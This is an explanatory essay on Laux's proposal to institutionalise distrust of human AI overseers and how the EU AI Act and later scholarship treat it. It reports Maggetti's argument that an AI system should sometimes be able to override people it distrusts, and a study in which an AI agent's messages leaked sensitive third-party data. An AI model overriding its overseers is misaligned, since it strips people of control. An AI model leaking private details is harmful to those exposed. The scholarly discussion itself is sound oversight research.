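Laux reached these predictions by reasoning, not measurement. Every asterisk is in the columns on competence, so he is more confident that the principles will improve incentives. But the article has less evidence about incentives. Most of the research on failing overseers concerns competence, including automation bias and algorithm aversion, and Laux writes that the effect of incentives on overseers "requires further research".

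The table also raises a problem for Laux's classification of overseers. He introduced the two degrees partly so that institutions could tailor remedies to each, but where a principle applies to both, the table gives the same expected effect for each. Laux replies that this is to be expected at such a general level, and that the effects may well differ in a particular AI system. His reply is reasonable, but it means that whoever designs the local system must tailor the remedies.

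The classification determines which principles apply, since Laux reserves periodical mandates and limited powers for second-degree overseers. This division is open to question. Laux counts boredom among the wrong incentives, and moving content moderators between tasks might reduce it, so rotation could help in cell C, where his table has "n/a".

### From better design to public trust

Laux claims that the principles would make oversight more trustworthy and that this could lead to well-placed trust. The first claim depends on the effects in the table. The second comes from Sztompka's theory of democracy, and Laux did not test it on AI. Since nobody can order people to trust, he thinks the most promising option is to show them that a system deserves trust. Even the most promising option may work badly. In a review earlier in 2023, Laux and colleagues called the EU's prospects of engineering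 citizens' trust uncertain. Citizens who don't know about an auditor's rotation, or don't understand it, have no reason to change their minds because of it.

Critics of human oversight could also cite Laux's demand for proof as a reason to remove the human, which he did not want. If institutions test overseers and publish the results, someone will compare the overseers with the AI, and in some tasks the AI will perform better. Under Green's proposal, however, which Laux largely endorses, an agency that cannot show effective oversight has not justified using the AI, so a poor result counts against the system as well as the overseer.

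Laux anticipates this reading at the end of the article and rejects it. He writes that the essence of oversight is "maintaining human control of technology", whatever the comparison shows. Distrust of overseers is meant to prevent the worst outcomes and help overseers perform better, and he does not accept it as an argument for "eradicating human control".

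## The adopted AI Act and the scholarly reception, 2023 to 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The final text is closer to Laux's principles than the draft he criticised, but there is no evidence that his article influenced it. Article 26, for example, requires deployers to choose competent overseers, a duty the Commission's draft had mentioned only in its preamble. As Sterz and colleagues point out, the Council and the Parliament both proposed making this duty binding. The Council did so in 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, four months before Laux's article came out.

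### What the Act requires of overseers

The Act does most to address overseers' competence and least to address their incentives, which Laux was most confident his principles would improve. Sterz and colleagues compared Articles 14 and 26 with their own conditions for effective oversight and found that the Act largely covers an overseer's power and knowledge. They found little in it about whether the overseer intends to do the job properly, because the law regulates actions and not intentions. Fines give organisations a reason to comply but don't directly change what an individual overseer gains by approving everything.

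Article 9 requires the provider to test the system, but nothing in the Act expressly requires anyone to test the people who will oversee it. The closest provision to Laux's written justification is Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, welcome this as a move from reacting to harm to anticipating it. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, but it doesn't have to show that the oversight works. The deployer then notifies the authority of the results, whereas Green would have made the system's use depend on public approval.

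The Act doesn't require auditors to rotate either. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but the same body can renew it after a new assessment. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and welfare, providers check their own systems, so there is no notified body to rotate.

| Principle | Closest provisions in the adopted Act | What Laux wanted beyond them |
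|---|---|---|
| Justification | Competent, trained overseers (Article 26); a description of oversight in some rights assessments (Article 27) | Experiments showing that overseers can do the job |
| Periodical mandates | Certificates that expire (Article 44) | Rotation of notified bodies |
| Collective decisions | Two people to confirm a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Wider use of group decisions |
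| Limited competence of institutions | Commission investigations of doubtful notified bodies (Article 37) | Several equally skilled institutions that check each other |
| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints (Article 85) and explanations (Article 86) | Appeals and possibly liability |
| Transparency | Notice that a high-risk system helps decide about someone (Article 26) or that they are dealing with a machine (Article 50) | Published results of tests on overseers |

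### Complaints, liability and delay

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article creates an appeal or requires the deployer to reconsider the decision. Article 86 doesn't mention the overseer, so a rejected applicant may learn what the software contributed without learning whether anyone checked it.

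In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive that Laux had discussed, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal removed both the loophole he had noticed for decisions with a human overseer and rules that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but only liability for defective products. Liability for careless oversight remains a matter for national law.

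The EU's Court of Justice did more to close the older loophole for token human approval in Article 22 of the GDPR with its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores that lenders use to decide on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court treats a score as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even where an employee formally has the power to decide. They conclude that a deployer can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The court considers the whole process, including how much the human contributes, which is close to what Laux wanted to know about overseers.

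The Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. There is therefore no enforcement record yet for judging whether Articles 14 and 26 improve oversight.

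The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). The International Organization for Standardization, where Laux had found nothing useful in 2023, has since begun work on guidance for human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105). Even a finished European standard would create only a presumption that a provider complies. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide for themselves whether oversight is effective, and warn that Article 14 is so vague that courts may reject some standards.

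### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They extend the duty of awareness to deployers and ask what would satisfy it. They argue that providers need to do more than add a warning to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and this means little if nobody checks whether the warning worked. Laux's position has shifted somewhat since 2023, when he did not think the draft could be read as requiring experiments on overseers. He and Ruschemeier now read the Act as requiring some assessment of whether the measures succeed, though they do not claim that it requires experiments.

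An authority would have trouble proving a breach. One wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, and repeating the overseer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs that overseers weren't paying attention.

Even the experts may lack a correct answer to compare the decisions with. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine hiring software whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's own test. But with groups this small, selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the overseer may reasonably consider the selection fair. EU non-discrimination law has also relied more on context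 than on fixed ratios. If the overseer approves the list, an expert cannot tell whether this was automation bias or sound judgment without first deciding what is fair.

Because the Act names only automation bias, it may also encourage the opposite error, in which overseers overrule a system that is right. A provider can reduce its legal risk by designing a system that prompts overseers to overrule it, and the wrong overrides then harm the deployer and the people affected.

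Laux and Ruschemeier also see a gap in who has to comply. A provider may declare that its system is not high-risk if, for instance, the system only follows up a completed human assessment and isn't meant to influence it without proper human review. Automation bias can give such a system more influence than its provider intended, but no authority checks the declaration before the system goes on the market. Once a system is declared not high-risk, the duty to make overseers aware of the bias doesn't apply. In the version they published in July 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier call for technical standards that refer to the current state of research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

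### An experiment on instructions and pay

Laux has also helped to run an experiment, though its participants were data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, recruited 307 people online to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to wheelchair users. They randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions:

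- Full rules ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required every ramp to have a handrail.
- Incomplete rules left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail.
- A general instruction said only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help.

About half the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if they correctly labelled at least eight of ten randomly chosen images.

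People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% under the incomplete rules and 74.9% under the general instruction. The difference was larger for entrances that had a barrier, where accuracy was 76% with the full rules and 60% with the general instruction. Overall accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, and the effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7%. People who could earn the bonus also took 27% longer per image.

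The group with the full rules did better partly because the researchers had used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. The group with incomplete rules did only slightly better than the group with the general instruction, which suggests that much of the gain came from knowing the criteria that the incomplete rules left out. Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building codes, and that people who had the rules still made mistakes.

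Annotators are only a proxy for overseers. These participants saw no machine recommendations, so the experiment could not measure automation bias. They worked for less than five minutes on average, and every image had a correct answer fixed in advance. Someone who oversees a welfare system may work for months, see mostly correct outputs, and have no agreed standard for the hard cases. The results therefore don't show that clearer rules or bonuses would improve oversight. The results better support Laux and colleagues' practical point that researchers can test human work on AI fairly cheaply through online platforms. The three see this as encouraging for proposals to require tests of oversight before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

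### Checklists or trials

Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing a possible "gold standard" against automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system. They propose a cheaper alternative, a checklist of the bias's known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026) consider the same choice in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, and also ask when an organisation should repeat its tests. A software update, for instance, can invalidate an old result. Regulators could reserve trials for systems where a missed error would do the most harm, and accept checklists for the rest.

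In remarks in February 2026, Laux again called for tests of oversight policies. He also expected that people would need AI tools to oversee fast AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A trial would then have to test the overseer and the tool together, because people can rely too much on the tool, just as they can on the system it monitors.

### How scholars have used the proposal

By April 2026, Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, had counted 50 citations of Laux's 2023 article, but several works suggest that many of the citing authors may have used it only as background.

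| Work | Connection to Laux | Use of his ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Baum, a co-author, later wrote with Laux | Background on oversight and technical standards |
| Eguiluz and colleagues | None known | Passing use of "institutionalised distrust" |
| Maggetti | None known | A one-sentence description of the approach |
| Gaube and colleagues | Laux is a co-author | Two citations in lists of sources |
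| Faas and colleagues | Baum is a co-author | Application of the 2026 classification |

The independent authors mostly adopted Laux's general idea. Eguiluz and colleagues want governance built on "institutionalised distrust", which they also call "structured distrust", meaning verification and challenge throughout an AI system's life. They say effective oversight under Article 14 requires this. But Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, and its only check on the overseers themselves is the two-person rule, so this account fits Laux's proposal better than the Act.

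Maggetti describes Laux's approach accurately, then extends distrust in a way Laux might not accept. Maggetti argues that in some high-stakes settings, an AI system should be able to question or even override people it has reason to distrust, and explores this idea through thought experiments about the Chernobyl disaster and a false nuclear alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983. Laux ends his article by insisting on human control, and Maggetti also worries about losing it.

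Maggetti also summarises research that bears on the six principles, though without connecting it to them. In one experiment, people approved more of AI-assisted policy decisions when officials had consulted citizens, which is a reason to restore some of the public participation that Laux dropped from Sztompka's list. In the same study, very detailed information about how the AI worked sometimes confused people. Laux partly anticipates this problem by demanding explanations that laypeople can understand.

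Work by Laux's circle doesn't develop the principles much either. Gaube and 19 colleagues replace his two degrees of overseer with three layers. One person may correct outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over time, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. They tried out a template for planning oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, they found a risk that the division of responsibility between two designated overseers would become unclear. This is a practical objection to collective decisions, which Laux expected to improve incentives.

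Faas and colleagues used the 2026 classification in a field study. For three months they followed eight university tutors who acted as asynchronous overseers, reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students after they had taken place. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and a way to share cases gave the tutors a sense of community, but their doubts remained. The study is small, but it supports Laux's concern about boredom. It also suggests that seeing an intervention have an effect is another incentive for overseers, one that Laux's article does not stress.

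None of these works discusses each of the six principles or tests them. Detailed criticism of the principles appears to be scarce, so the lack of published objections is weak evidence that they would work.

### Whether better institutions are enough

The most serious objection comes from critics of human oversight in general. Oversight depends on people noticing a machine's errors and acting on them. If they do not, adding more people may only add more unreliable checks. Bainbridge had already pointed out that it is difficult for staff to correct a machine that outperforms them. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. They also write that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

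Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, provide evidence that human oversight can fail badly when people are unprepared for it. They asked 300 people in the United States to write a message, such as a reply to a friend, and then compare it with one by an AI agent that had access to private data. The agent's message always revealed something sensitive, for example that another job candidate's father was in hospital, but 48% of participants preferred it or considered both messages equally good. Harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who considered both equally good had sent it too. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

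The study shows that giving someone the power to reject an output is not enough. It can't show how much a trained overseer would miss, because the participants were ordinary users and the researchers did not mention privacy until after the choice.

Laux can accept this result because he never assumed that overseers are competent. His justification principle would require a company that relied on its users to catch privacy leaks to test those users first, and results like these would count against releasing the agent. Second-degree overseers could also find a pattern across thousands of messages that no single user would notice. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the AI Act, which requires human oversight largely without testing it, than against Laux's proposal.

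Laux's proposal does less to address the loss of expertise. Auditors and appeal bodies need people who can judge the work without the machine, and rotating overseers or combining them in groups doesn't train such people. A team that passes a test today may fail it after two years of relying on the system. AI tools could help overseers keep up with fast agents, but someone would have to check the tools. If no group of people can pass the test even with such tools, the remaining options are to limit in advance what the system may do or not to use it.
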